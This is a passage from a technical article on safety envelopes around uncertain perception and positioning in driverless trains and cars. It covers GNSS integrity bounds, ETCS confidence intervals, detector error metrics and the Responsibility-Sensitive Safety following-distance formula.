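# Safety Envelopes Around Uncertain Perception in Autonomous Trains and Vehicles

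## Safety envelopes and perception error

A safety envelope is a region around an estimated state, such as a position, a speed or the outline of an object, that an automated vehicle assumes contains the true state when it decides what is safe. Driverless trains and cars need envelopes because they rely on estimates computed from wheel sensors, satellite receivers, cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), and each estimate has some error. Railways and aviation developed ways to bound such errors long before vehicles used neural networks. Neural networks, which learn their task from labelled examples, now produce many of the estimates, and their errors are much harder to bound.

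If a car's perception system reports a stationary lorry 100 m ahead when the back of the lorry is really 96 m ahead, a car aiming to stop 3 m short will brake for a point 97 m away, which is 1 m past the lorry's rear bumper. Braking at 6 m/s², it is still doing about 12 km/h when it hits. A train approaching a buffer stop has the same problem if its equipment places its front end 4 m behind where it really is. Railways allow for this kind of error with a "confidence interval", the stretch of track within which the system must assume the front end lies.

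The perception error is the reported value minus the true value, here +4 m. In *ATOM-CBF*, a paper on safe control with learned perception, Yun and Azizan (2025) write x̂ = x + e(x), meaning that the estimate equals the true state plus an error that depends on that state. The controller receives only x̂. Had the report read 92 m, the car would have stopped 7 m short of the lorry, wasting only a few metres of road. Most perception errors are similarly dangerous in one direction and only waste time or capacity in the other. The dangerous direction depends on how the estimate is used. For example, a train that overstates how far it has travelled will stop early, but it may also report the track behind it clear too soon.

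### Error, bound and limit

A car cannot measure the actual error in its estimate, but it can compute a bound on that error, such as 3 m. In satellite navigation, a protection level is a bound that the system computes as it moves and that the true error may exceed only with a stated tiny probability. The limit is the largest bound that the operation tolerates, and it follows from the geometry of the task. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), written at Ford, uses the aviation term alert limit and sets it at 1.40 m along the road for a passenger car on a US freeway.

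Suppose that some operation stays safe as long as the error is below 5 m, so that the limit is 5 m. The outcomes then look like this:

| Actual error | Claimed bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 m | Safe, and the operation goes ahead |
| 1 m | 7 m | Unavailable, although the estimate was good |
| 6 m | 7 m | Unavailable, and rightly so |
| 4 m | 3 m | Misleading: the error has broken the bound but not the limit |
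| 6 m | 3 m | Hazardously misleading |

Only the last row is an immediate danger, because the machine proceeds on a bound that looks small enough while the true error exceeds both the bound and the limit. The row above it is a near miss, where nothing has gone wrong yet but the machine is relying on a bound that does not hold.

Engineers plot these cases on the Stanford diagram, which a Stanford University laboratory introduced in 1997 to judge the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), a US network that corrects GPS signals for aircraft. Each point is one moment, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the claimed bound on the vertical axis. The bound held at points above the diagonal. A horizontal and a vertical line mark the alert limit. The system is unavailable at points above the horizontal line, and its output is hazardously misleading at points below that line and to the right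 of the vertical one. Stanford WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics* plots data from a fixed antenna at a surveyed spot, because the test needs the true position, which an aircraft in service does not have. With an alert limit of 30 m for horizontal position error, the system was available more than 99.999% of the time. For vertical error, where satellite geometry is weaker and the limits were 12 m and 20 m, availability was 99.671%, below the long-term requirement of 99.9%, even though the bounds met the safety requirement.

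That result separates two properties, integrity risk and availability. Integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds its bound without a timely warning, though Navipedia, the European Space Agency's reference site on satellite navigation, counts only errors beyond the alert limit. Availability is the share of time in which the envelope is small enough for normal operation. Widening the bound lowers integrity risk but also reduces availability. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, by Pullen, Walter and Enge, reports that 95% of WAAS vertical errors between July and September 2010 were under 1.2 m and the largest was 7 m. The smallest bounds were 10 to 15 m, and some reached 40 m, above the 35 m limit for the most demanding approach.

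A diagram with no broken bounds can also mislead. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, give the example of a receiver tracking eight satellites, one of which has a 25 m ranging fault. With all eight in use, the fault shifts the computed height by about 4 m, well within the bound of 33.3 m. If the receiver loses a particular one of the other satellites, the same fault shifts the height by just over 50 m, but the bound grows only to 48.6 m. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, therefore recompute the diagram for every usable combination of satellites. On one day's data from a test system in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram contained no broken bounds, while the recomputed one contained a huge number.

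### What an average leaves out

Accuracy figures describe ordinary performance. An error of 1.2 m at 95% means that 19 errors in 20 are smaller than 1.2 m, but it doesn't limit the size of the twentieth. Walter and colleagues explain that large errors are hard to predict because small errors tend to follow a bell curve but the tails rarely do, since conditions change and some errors come from a wider distribution. They illustrate this with 2,900 simulated errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 that have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% point is 2.04 for this mixture and 2.06 for a single bell curve with the same overall spread, so an accuracy test would hardly tell them apart. But errors larger than 6 occur about 9 times in 100,000 in the mixture and about once in 100 million under the single curve, so extrapolating from the curve would underestimate their frequency by a factor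 of more than 8,000.

Collecting more data is a slow way to verify very low failure rates. Pullen and colleagues think hundreds or thousands of independent samples are enough to estimate a 95% error, but aviation allows only one failure in ten million 150-second approaches, or one in 47.5 years of approaches. For highly automated cars, Julien, Bryant and colleagues, in *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity*, expect a target below one dangerous position error in 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of continuous driving. They tested their bound at a much looser target of one failure in 100,000 measurements. In 112,405 measurements on real roads, one error, in the vertical direction, exceeded its bound, about as many as expected at that target. The test is good evidence at that level but very weak evidence for failure rates a thousand times lower.

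Experts also disagree about what the probability should average over. Aviation requires the bound to hold at the worst time and place for which the service claims to be available, so good performance on a calm day cannot offset poor performance on a stormy one. Pullen and colleagues argue that users on land can reasonably average over everything they do not know in advance, and estimate that this could shrink WAAS vertical bounds by a factor of four. The risk is that an envelope that holds in 999 cases out of 1,000 may still fail every time in a kind of fog that makes up one case in 1,000.

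### Boxes, scores and misses

An object detector takes a camera image or lidar scan and returns detection boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a box where there is no object. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. Developers measure errors and set margins using a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Conformal prediction, for example, sets margins from the ranked errors on this set.

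Testers commonly use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together, to decide whether a box matches an object. Identical boxes score 1. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) scored the image boxes of a camera-based detector for trains at a threshold of 0.5. Seen from above, a 12 m lorry scores 8/16 = 0.5 if the detector gets its width exactly right but places it 4 m too far away or 4 m too near.

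IoU therefore doesn't show whether a predicted box is too near or too far from the vehicle, and neither does the plain distance between the predicted and real positions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle, with its near side no farther away than the object's real near side. In the group's earlier driving simulations, a score that included this condition had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, against 0.699 for mean average precision, the standard summary of detection quality. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021), from Waymo, had already made a similar case and proposed measuring errors in the distance from the vehicle to the object's boundary.

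Misses and false alarms also differ in their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures false alarms by the speed lost to unnecessary braking and misses by the braking needed to avoid a collision. On one recorded drive, a phantom object persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car unnecessarily by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). On another drive, the detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding it would have taken braking of up to 2.4 m/s², which is ordinary but would still have needed something to trigger it. Between 65% and 93% of the errors examined fell below the paper's thresholds for concern. This fits the view in *PEM* (2023), a paper on simulating perception errors, that an error is critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour.

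Even the number of misses depends on how testers define them. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists choices for testers, including whether to count a single missed frame in the middle of a track and whether to penalize the detector for its computing time.

### Why a network's errors are hard to characterise

Engineers can model a slipping wheel from physics, but they have no equivalent model for a neural network, so they have to estimate its error distribution from samples. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists seven sources of uncertainty: the definition of the concept (such as who counts as a pedestrian), the coverage of the development data, the scene, the sensor, the labels, the trained model, and any mismatch between development and operation.

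Large errors are rare and come from a mixture of circumstances. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a generative model that imitates a detector's mistakes. It reproduced them more closely than either a single bell curve for all scenes or models that treated each object separately. A safety margin based on the same standard deviation everywhere would fit the errors poorly, as the single bell curve did.

Errors in estimated distance grow sharply as objects get farther away. In the railway detector of Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues, the mean distance error was 10 m for objects within 50 m and 75 m for objects 200 to 250 m away. The overall mean was 17 m because most of the labelled objects were close. An earlier training stage had a lower overall error, 15 m, but a much higher error at long range, 137 m. Its data included road scenes that helped it at short range. Choosing by the average would have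 meant picking the wrong version for a train, which may need 1,000 m to stop, compared with about 70 m for a car.

Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, found the same inversion among networks that estimate distance from a single camera. The network with the best overall score had a mean relative error of 16% overall but 78% beyond 200 m, where the network with the worst overall score did best, with 57%. All the networks also placed distant objects too near. This is bias, an error with a consistent sign, so averaging over many frames does not remove it. Underestimating distance is the safer error for stopping, but it makes the vehicle brake for things that are still far off. Developers can correct a bias they have measured, though Czarnecki and Salay point out that some uncertainty about the correction always remains.

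Darkness, weather, clutter and unfamiliar places also affect perception error. Yun and Azizan warn that the true error can far exceed a bound that held before when inputs are unlike the training data.

Errors also persist from frame to frame, because whatever hides a car in one frame, such as glare or an odd paint scheme, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Kaul and colleagues, for example, found a miss that lasted 16 seconds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker (software that links detections over time) drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, and another 5 misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten and the misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. The actual probability is higher because the misses are correlated.

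The labels used to measure perception error also contain errors. Annotators usually fit 3D boxes to lidar points at an object's edges, and researchers seldom check the accuracy of those boxes. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) documents misplaced boxes in several driving datasets. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds missing, misaligned and wrongly classified boxes, including in KITTI, a widely used road dataset. If a calibration set lacks a label for a pedestrian, a detector that misses that pedestrian is not penalized. A safety margin measured against misplaced boxes may not cover the actual objects.

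Many networks can report their own uncertainty, but the reports are not reliable enough to solve the problem. One common approach trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a warning, but the networks can agree and still be wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real drive at 25 mph towards a stop sign that a person partly hid. The models agreed that no sign was there, and the approach was unsafe. Yun and Azizan found this problem in their calibration data, where some inputs had an uncertainty score near zero despite a real error. They filter out inputs with unusual scores, because a few such cases would inflate the margin for every other input. This keeps the margin usable, but it also discards some cases in which the network was wrong and gave no warning.

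## How a train bounds its own position

The European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's standard system for supervising train speed, describes a train's position as its distance along the track from the last reference point it passed. Each reference point is a group of balises, which are transponders between the rails. The onboard equipment keeps a confidence interval around that distance for the train's front end.

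### Measuring from a balise

The cycle starts when the train runs over a balise group. An antenna under the train reads the group's identity, and the on-board equipment measures distance from there, mainly by counting wheel turns (odometry). A wheel that spins under power turns too often, so the equipment overstates the distance. A wheel that slides under braking turns too little, so the train is closer to whatever lies ahead than the equipment reports. A worn wheel is smaller than the size set in the software, so the equipment overstates every kilometre by the same percentage. These errors accumulate, so the interval has to widen as the train moves. Reading the next balise group removes them, and the interval shrinks again.

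The limits come from UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), one of the ETCS specifications written by a consortium of signalling suppliers. For a measured distance s, the equipment may allow for an error of at most 5 m + 5% of s in each direction. The 5 m includes the error in detecting where the balise is. The balise may also lie slightly away from its recorded place, so its location accuracy comes on top. Europe's Rail's *D21.1* (2025), a requirements report from the EU's rail research partnership, writes the result as:

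half-width = balise location accuracy + 5 m + 5% × distance travelled since the balise group

With a balise accuracy of 5 m, a train that has run 1,000 m has a half-width of 5 + 5 + 50 = 60 m, so its front end could be anywhere in 120 m of track. The half-width drops to 10 m at the next balise group. If the train fails to read that group, the half-width keeps growing and reaches 110 m after 2,000 m. As a first step, Europe's Rail asks for the odometry error to fall from 5% to 2%, which would reduce the half-width after 1,000 m to 30 m.

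The formula sets the interval's maximum width, and equipment that measures well may use a narrower one. It doesn't limit how often the true position falls outside the interval. For safety, UNISIG separately requires the equipment to compute a safe confidence interval even when it malfunctions. If a train's wheels slide on wet leaves or its wheel sensor fails, the interval may therefore exceed the 5% limit and the train may lose time, but the interval must still contain the train's front end. Under the specification, suppliers propose how to demonstrate their odometry's performance.

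Because the permitted width depends only on the distance from the last group, engineers control it through where they place the balises. Swiss rules, which Europe's Rail uses as an example, allow at most 1,500 m between groups and at most 100 m between a group and the next ETCS stopping marker. These distances give permitted half-widths of up to 80 m on the open line and 10 m at the marker, not counting balise accuracy. Planners can calculate these limits for every point on a line before any train runs.

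### Which end of the interval counts

The two ends of the interval protect against different dangers. The max safe front end is the furthest forward that the train's front could be, and the min safe front end is the furthest back.

The equipment uses the max safe front end when braking to protect a danger point, such as a set of points that another train may cross. Suppose a train needs 400 m to stop in an emergency and the half-width of its confidence interval is 60 m. The equipment orders emergency braking when the max safe front end is 400 m from the danger point, which is when the estimated front end is 460 m away. The train stops 60 m short if the estimate is exactly right, and at the danger point if it is really 60 m further on than estimated.

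ETCS treats the end of authority, the point up to which the train has permission to run, less strictly. A train must not pass it, but a danger point may lie some way beyond, so Europe's Rail does not class a small overrun as dangerous. For this point, the equipment applies the ordinary service brake based on the train's estimated position, with no margin for position error. A train can therefore approach its normal stopping place without having to stop 60 m short, while the emergency curve protects the danger point beyond the end of authority.

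If the train passes its end of authority, the equipment triggers an emergency stop called a train trip. In ETCS Level 2, where trains receive permissions by radio, the trip happens only when the min safe front end has passed the limit. Using the max safe front end instead would trip trains that had stopped correctly. The real front end may therefore be up to a full interval past the limit, 120 m in the example, when the trip begins.

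The trackside system may release a section of track to another train only when the whole of the first train has certainly left it. It therefore assumes the train is as far back as it could be, the opposite of the assumption for braking, and subtracts the train's longest possible length from the min safe front end. A 200 m train with an estimated front end 1,000 m past the balise and a half-width of 60 m may still have its tail at 740 m, although the tail is probably near 800 m. This calculation assumes that no wagons have come loose, so the train must monitor that it is still complete. The ERTMS Users Group's *Railways Localisation System* (2019), a statement of what a group of European railways want from positioning, mentions safe length and integrity information as one way to obtain the rear position and calls the accuracy the railways want notoriously challenging for freight trains.

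This second calculation matters little on many lines, because axle counters or electrical circuits in the track detect when a section is empty. It becomes essential if railways remove that equipment and rely on reports from trains. UNISIG allows a reported position to be up to 1 s old when the train starts sending it, and a train at 160 km/h covers 44 m in that time. This delay is safe for releasing track, since the train has usually moved further from the section by then.

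A train also needs a margin for error in its measured speed. The on-board speed must be accurate to ±2 km/h below 30 km/h, with the tolerance rising steadily to ±12 km/h at 500 km/h. At 160 km/h it is about 4.8 km/h. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² takes about 1,410 m to stop from 160 km/h and 1,495 m from 164.8 km/h, so a speed error within the tolerance can add 85 m to the stopping distance, more than the 60 m position margin. UNISIG also requires a safe speed interval after a malfunction, but only while the equipment supervises braking towards a target and its allowance for speed error is active.

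### What the width costs

Where the trackside relies on reported positions, the position intervals of two successive trains both add to the gap between them. The second train must stop short of the rearmost possible tail of the first, and its equipment measures from its own foremost possible front end. With half-widths of 60 m on both trains, the gap grows by 120 m. Covering that distance takes 2.7 s at 160 km/h but almost 11 s at 40 km/h, a substantial part of the headway on a high-density line, which Europe's Rail defines as under 120 s.

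A wide interval has the same effect at junctions. Europe's Rail wants a standard set of points to be released within 2 s and a critical one within 0.5 s. A train at 40 km/h takes 5.4 s to run 60 m, so a 60 m interval would miss the 2 s target on its own. Even a 10 m interval, which the train covers in 0.9 s, would miss the 0.5 s target. At level crossings, a wide interval keeps the barriers down for longer.

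On open track the width matters much less. Braking distances are many times longer than the interval, and if the control centre keeps extending the train's authority, the danger point stays far ahead. SNCF, the French national railway, simulated the effect with NExTEO, a signalling system for dense suburban lines. Half-widths below 80 m did not reduce capacity except where trains stopped in stations. Europe's Rail notes that this agrees closely with the Swiss balise rules, whose figures of 80 m and 10 m were derived differently. The simulation covers only one kind of railway, and results might differ on a line that mixes freight and fast passenger trains.

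A wide confidence interval causes the most difficulty at platforms. If a danger point lies just past the stopping position, the max safe front end reaches the emergency braking curve while the train is still short of that position. ETCS can then allow a low release speed, at which the train approaches the end of its authority without a braking curve and relies on the trip to stop it. Railways want to use release speeds less because they give weaker protection.

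The ERTMS Users Group warned in 2019 that equipment meeting the 5 m + 5% limit does not always perform satisfactorily in operation. For ordinary running, it asked for a half-width of 10 m below 40 km/h and, above that, the distance the train covers in 1 s. It asked for 1 m for parking and coupling, and 0.5 m at three standard deviations for automatic stopping at platforms, though the 0.5 m is an accuracy figure without a safety role. The group chose the strictest figure whenever its members disagreed, and acknowledged that on-board equipment alone might not meet all these figures.

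### Positioning without counting wheels

The Advanced Safe Train Positioning (ASTP) programme of Europe's Rail aims to replace most balises with satellite positioning, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and a digital map of the track. Satellite receivers would use corrections from EGNOS, the European counterpart of WAAS. The system finds an absolute position and matches it to the map to get a distance from a reference point that ETCS can use.

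Because the train no longer corrects its position only at balises, the interval does not grow linearly with distance. Its width depends on satellite signal quality, the drift of the inertial sensors and the time since the last good fix, and it can grow or shrink anywhere. This makes the width harder for planners to predict than with the balise system, so Europe's Rail needed a new way to specify how wide the interval may be, and it compared two models.

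The speed-dependent model sets the half-width limit at 10 m or the distance travelled in 1 s, whichever is larger. The fixed-value model sets it at 60 m on ordinary track and at 10 m for trains that stop in constrained areas such as stations and busy junctions. The table compares both with the present ceiling, assuming a balise accuracy of 5 m.

| Situation | Present ETCS | Speed-dependent | Fixed values |
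|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping in a station, 100 m past a balise group | 15 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 160 km/h, 1,000 m past a group | 60 m | 44 m | 60 m |
| 340 km/h, 1,500 m past a group | 85 m | 94 m | 60 m |
| Slow freight train at 20 km/h on open track, 1,500 m past a group | 85 m | 10 m | 60 m |

The last row shows why Europe's Rail recommended fixed values, at least as a first approach. Any train may have to run slowly anywhere, for example behind a delayed train, so the speed-dependent model would require 10 m over the entire network. Europe's Rail considered that unrealistic, and unnecessary for a slow train in open country. With fixed values, engineers know where they need 10 m and can add a balise there if satellite reception is poor.

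The recommendation did not specify how to apply the limits. One option was to send the boundaries of the areas to the train through the digital map. The working group preferred to keep the limits out of the equipment and treat them as contractual targets that engineers check when they design a line. The System Pillar, the part of Europe's Rail that decides the overall architecture, preferred to store them in the map. It also suggested capping the old formula at 60 m, so that a train with good odometry keeps the narrow interval it has just after a balise.

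### When the interval is too wide

In ASTP terms, the limits are the maximum accepted underestimation and the maximum accepted overestimation. Underestimation is how much further forward the train may be than its estimate, and overestimation is how much further back. These limits correspond to the alert limit in aviation, but exceeding them has a milder consequence. If the on-board interval grows to 75 m where the limit is 60 m, the position remains safe to use because the interval still contains the train. The train may have to brake earlier or the trackside may release points later, and the excess counts as unavailability.

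Europe's Rail derives its availability target for positioning from the delay a line can tolerate. A line that should be available 99.9% of the time can have 43.2 minutes of disruption a month. Europe's Rail assigns half of that to signalling and a third of signalling's share, 7.2 minutes, to positioning. An average of ten trains an hour over the whole month gives 432,000 minutes of train operation, so positioning must be available about 99.998% of the time. The target depends on these shares, which are a judgement.

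Sudden changes in the width of the confidence interval cause a problem that balise odometry mostly avoids. If satellite reception fails while a train follows a braking curve, its max safe front end can jump forward past the emergency limit, and the train brakes hard even though its actual position has not jumped. Europe's Rail would accept one such intervention a year in a fleet of ten trains running 14 hours a day, or about 2 in 100,000 hours of operation. The rate its document prints beside this example is ten times lower.

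ASTP also responds to faults differently from today's ETCS equipment, which must keep computing a safe interval after a malfunction, however wide that interval becomes. ASTP must withhold any safety-related output that it cannot make safe and flag the function as degraded. It must still supply speed and distance travelled while it searches for a trusted position. A train without a valid position can move only in restricted modes until it establishes one.

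A train also needs a known starting point for its interval when it starts up. If it stored its last position and a separate detector confirms that it moved no more than 2 m while switched off, ASTP can use the stored position. If the train moved farther, it has to determine its position again from satellites and the map, and Europe's Rail does not guarantee that this will finish before departure.

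### Losing the satellites

Tunnels, cuttings and forests along railways block satellite signals. Löffler and Bengtsson (2024), in *Train Localization During GNSS Outages*, cite a survey of 80,000 km of track in which satellite positioning was missing 18% of the time, mostly for less than ten minutes at a time. Their method estimates the train's position during short gaps using one inertial sensor and a track map. On a curve, the train's rate of turn equals its speed multiplied by the track's curvature, and its sideways acceleration equals its speed squared multiplied by the curvature. The software follows 1,000 guesses of the train's position and speed and keeps those that, according to the map, best fit the measurements.

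On recorded data from a German branch line, position errors stayed below 10 m in outages of up to 30 s. The three-standard-deviation error was 11.3 m, against 17.7 m for a more conventional filter that also used the map. The method depends on curves, since the sensor has nothing to match on straight track. The reference position came from a better satellite receiver projected onto the map, so the test could not reveal errors shared by the method and the reference. An outage of several minutes would be much harder to handle, which is one reason wheel sensors are likely to remain in use.

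Larger trials have used them together. Inside GNSS's *ESA funded project enables moving block operations in european rail* describes EGNSS MATE, a project in which Swiss Federal Railways tested map-assisted positioning. According to Roth, the test equipment combined a satellite receiver, an inertial unit, and wheel-rotation and optical speed sensors with a map of the track's shape and connections. The project's long-term aim is moving block, in which the system continuously calculates the safe distance between trains instead of dividing the line into fixed sections.

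### Two very different probabilities

Europe's Rail asks for an estimated position within ±5 m of the truth 95.4% of the time (two standard deviations on a bell curve), which allows larger errors for almost 3 minutes in every hour. The confidence interval has to meet a far stricter standard. Europe's Rail gives a tolerable hazard rate of one in a billion per hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous operation, for a train's real front end passing a danger point without ETCS detecting it.

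The 5 m figure governs service braking and accurate stopping, where a larger error causes delay or inconvenience, while the one-in-a-billion figure governs emergency braking. Deriving one from the other causes problems. If errors followed a normal distribution, 5 m at 95.4% would correspond to a standard deviation of 2.5 m, and a bound that fails with a probability of one in a billion would lie 6.1 standard deviations out, at about 15 m. That is already wider than the 10 m allowed in stations. This calculation gives only the scale, because a rate per hour is a different quantity from a probability at one instant, and real errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

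The project's technical notes quote a draft requirement of 1.25 m near stations and 4 m elsewhere, but the published report uses 5 m for both. A system that only just meets the 5 m figure everywhere would need additional evidence, such as a nearby balise, to support a 10 m interval. Europe's Rail is relying on demonstrators to confirm whether the figures are achievable. The section on evidence for envelopes covers the separate problem of demonstrating a rate of one in a billion.

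### Telling parallel tracks apart

The ETCS interval bounds a train's position only along the track. This is enough today because each balise belongs to one track and trackside equipment detects how the points are set. Without balises, the train has to determine which track it is on. Parallel tracks often lie only about 4 m apart, so a sideways error that would be trivial along the line could make the train locate itself on the wrong track and take another train's permission to move as its own.

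Winter, Willert and Adamy (2019), in *Train-borne Localization Exploiting Track-Geometry Constraints*, tested how often satellite and inertial sensors could meet the required sideways accuracy of ±1.5 m. They used a receiver without correction data on a 5.7 km section of a branch line in the Erzgebirge, in eastern Germany, with forest, tight curves and steep slopes. Their filter works out during the journey whether the train is on a straight or a circular arc, and uses that shape to limit the sideways error. At a confidence level of 99.73%, it achieved ±1.5 m about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a standard filter and 0% for satellite positioning alone. Along the track, their filter stayed within ±5 m for 83% of the time.

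The trial is old, and corrections and a good map would improve the results. The researchers had no better reference for the true position, so they measured the uncertainty that each filter reported for itself. A filter that underestimated its own error would therefore score well. Even if the 99.73% figure is accurate, 27 cases in 10,000 fall outside the bound, which is far too many for a safety function.

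The difficulty persists in the 2025 work. The ERTMS Users Group had required track selectivity, the ability to tell which track a train is on, for every use it considered. Europe's Rail repeats an earlier project's assessment that current technology cannot guarantee track selectivity at safety integrity level 4, the strictest of the four railway levels, so that project kept balises as an input. Europe's Rail also found it hard to determine at that level, from on-board sensors alone, which branch a train has taken at a set of points.

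It proposes telling the train how the points are set. If the train knows which track it was on before the junction and that the points are set to the left, it can find its next track on the map. The working group rejected sending the train's assigned route instead, because the trackside uses the train's reported position to assign that route. The train would then be using the route to confirm the position it was based on, and an error could go unnoticed without an independent check. Point status avoids this circularity, but it must be current, it is unavailable when the detector on the points fails, and some older mechanical and electrical installations cannot transmit it.

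ASTP reports the position of a fixed point on the vehicle that carries it, preferably the pivot of a bogie (a wheel assembly), rather than the front of the train. While a train crosses a junction, that point may still be on the old track when the front has entered the new one, so the ETCS equipment has to work out for itself which track the front is on. The System Pillar proposed assuming that ASTP will not help detect which tracks are occupied, which would leave that job to equipment on the ground.

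### Cameras and learned positioning

A camera could help with both problems. It measures motion against the scenery, so a sliding wheel does not corrupt the measurement, and it may show which rails the train follows at a junction. There is little published evidence. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) includes a test of visual odometry, in which entrants estimate a single camera's motion from successive images. Its 50 video scenes, 30 for training and 20 for testing, contain 8,720 frames and cover 11.73 km. The paper lists large slip and unknown branch directions at points as expected difficulties, even though rails constrain the train's movement.

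An average scene covers about 235 m and lasts 20 s. That is enough to compare algorithms, but drift builds up over longer distances, and a train may run 1,500 m between balise groups. The whole set contains about 16 minutes of travel, which is too little to learn much about rare failures. The reference positions come from satellite and inertial measurements, so errors in those measurements also affect the test results. An older railway dataset, Nordland, covers a 728 km journey in Norway in each of four seasons, but it lacks the train's orientation and the camera's technical parameters, which are necessary for a precise test of motion estimates.

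Europe's Rail is also testing positioning within complete automated trains. Its demonstrator on a working regional line in Czechia, described in a paper for the TRA 2026 transport conference, combines safe positioning with perception, remote control and automated decisions. To decide whether an object is on the line ahead, the software has to place the map's track in the camera's view, which depends on the train's heading as well as its location along the track. A heading error of a tenth of a degree shifts the expected track sideways by 1.7 m at 1,000 m, more than the distance between the rails.

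## How road vehicles turn perception error into distance and lane margins

A train follows a track, and the points it must not pass are fixed. A car has to keep clear of vehicles that can brake without warning and stay between lane lines that leave less than a metre to spare on each side. Road vehicles therefore need one envelope for the distance to the vehicle ahead and another for their position in the lane.

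### The following-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, published in 2017. It turns principles such as "don't hit the car in front of you" into mathematical conditions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each rule as a condition that the software can check from current positions and speeds, paired with a "proper response", such as braking, that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition still holds. The guarantee also requires other road users to behave within stated limits.

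For one car following another in a single lane, the gap must be larger than

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or larger than zero if d is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car can accelerate at up to a and will then brake at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can without warning, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only at b_r.

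Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 s for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_r and 8 m/s² for b_f. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel at the current speed before braking starts | 6.0 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating during that time | 0.1 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) | Braking distance of the rear car | 53.0 m |
| − v_f² / (2 b_f) | Braking distance of the front car | −25.0 m |
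| Total | Required gap | 34.1 m |

The last term subtracts the distance the front car will cover while it stops. Without that term the gap would have to be 59.1 m, so the result depends heavily on the estimated speed of the front car.

Hasuo's proof assumes that b_f is larger than b_r. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car can brake harder than the front one. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for 0.5 s before braking. The formula requires a gap of 21.3 m, which would let the rear car stop behind the point where the front car stops. But the gap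 shrinks by 23.5 m before their speeds match, so the cars would collide while both were still moving. Koopman and his co-authors add a second calculation for such cases and take the larger of the two distances.

### What wrong inputs do to the distance

The formula assumes perfect perception. Czarnecki criticizes this in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, as do Li, Wu and colleagues in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*.

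Suppose the perception system reports the front car at 20 m/s when it is really doing 19 m/s. The slower car needs less road to stop, so the required gap is 36.6 m instead of 34.1 m, and the error makes the calculated gap 2.4 m too short. This shortfall is roughly v_f / b_f metres for each 1 m/s of error, so it grows with speed and reaches 3.7 m at 30 m/s. An error in the measured gap adds directly to the shortfall, so if the system reports the front car's bumper 1 m too far away, the following car ends up 1 m too close.

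The table applies the same arithmetic to every input at 20 m/s.

| Input | Assumed | True | Hidden distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 35 m | 34 m | 1.0 m |
| Front car's speed | 20 m/s | 19 m/s | 2.4 m |
| Rear car's own speed | 20 m/s | 21 m/s | 5.6 m |
| Response time | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 3.1 m |
| Front car's braking | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 5.0 m |
| Rear car's braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 17.7 m |

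Errors in a car's own speed and in the speed of the car ahead can partly cancel. Radar measures how fast the gap is changing, and if the car adds this to its own speed to estimate the speed of the car ahead, an error in its own speed makes both speeds wrong by the same amount. If it underestimates both by 1 m/s, the hidden distance is 3.0 m instead of 5.6 m. Response time also depends on perception. A tracker that takes an extra 0.1 s to register that the car ahead is braking adds as much hidden distance as a brake actuator that responds 0.1 s late.

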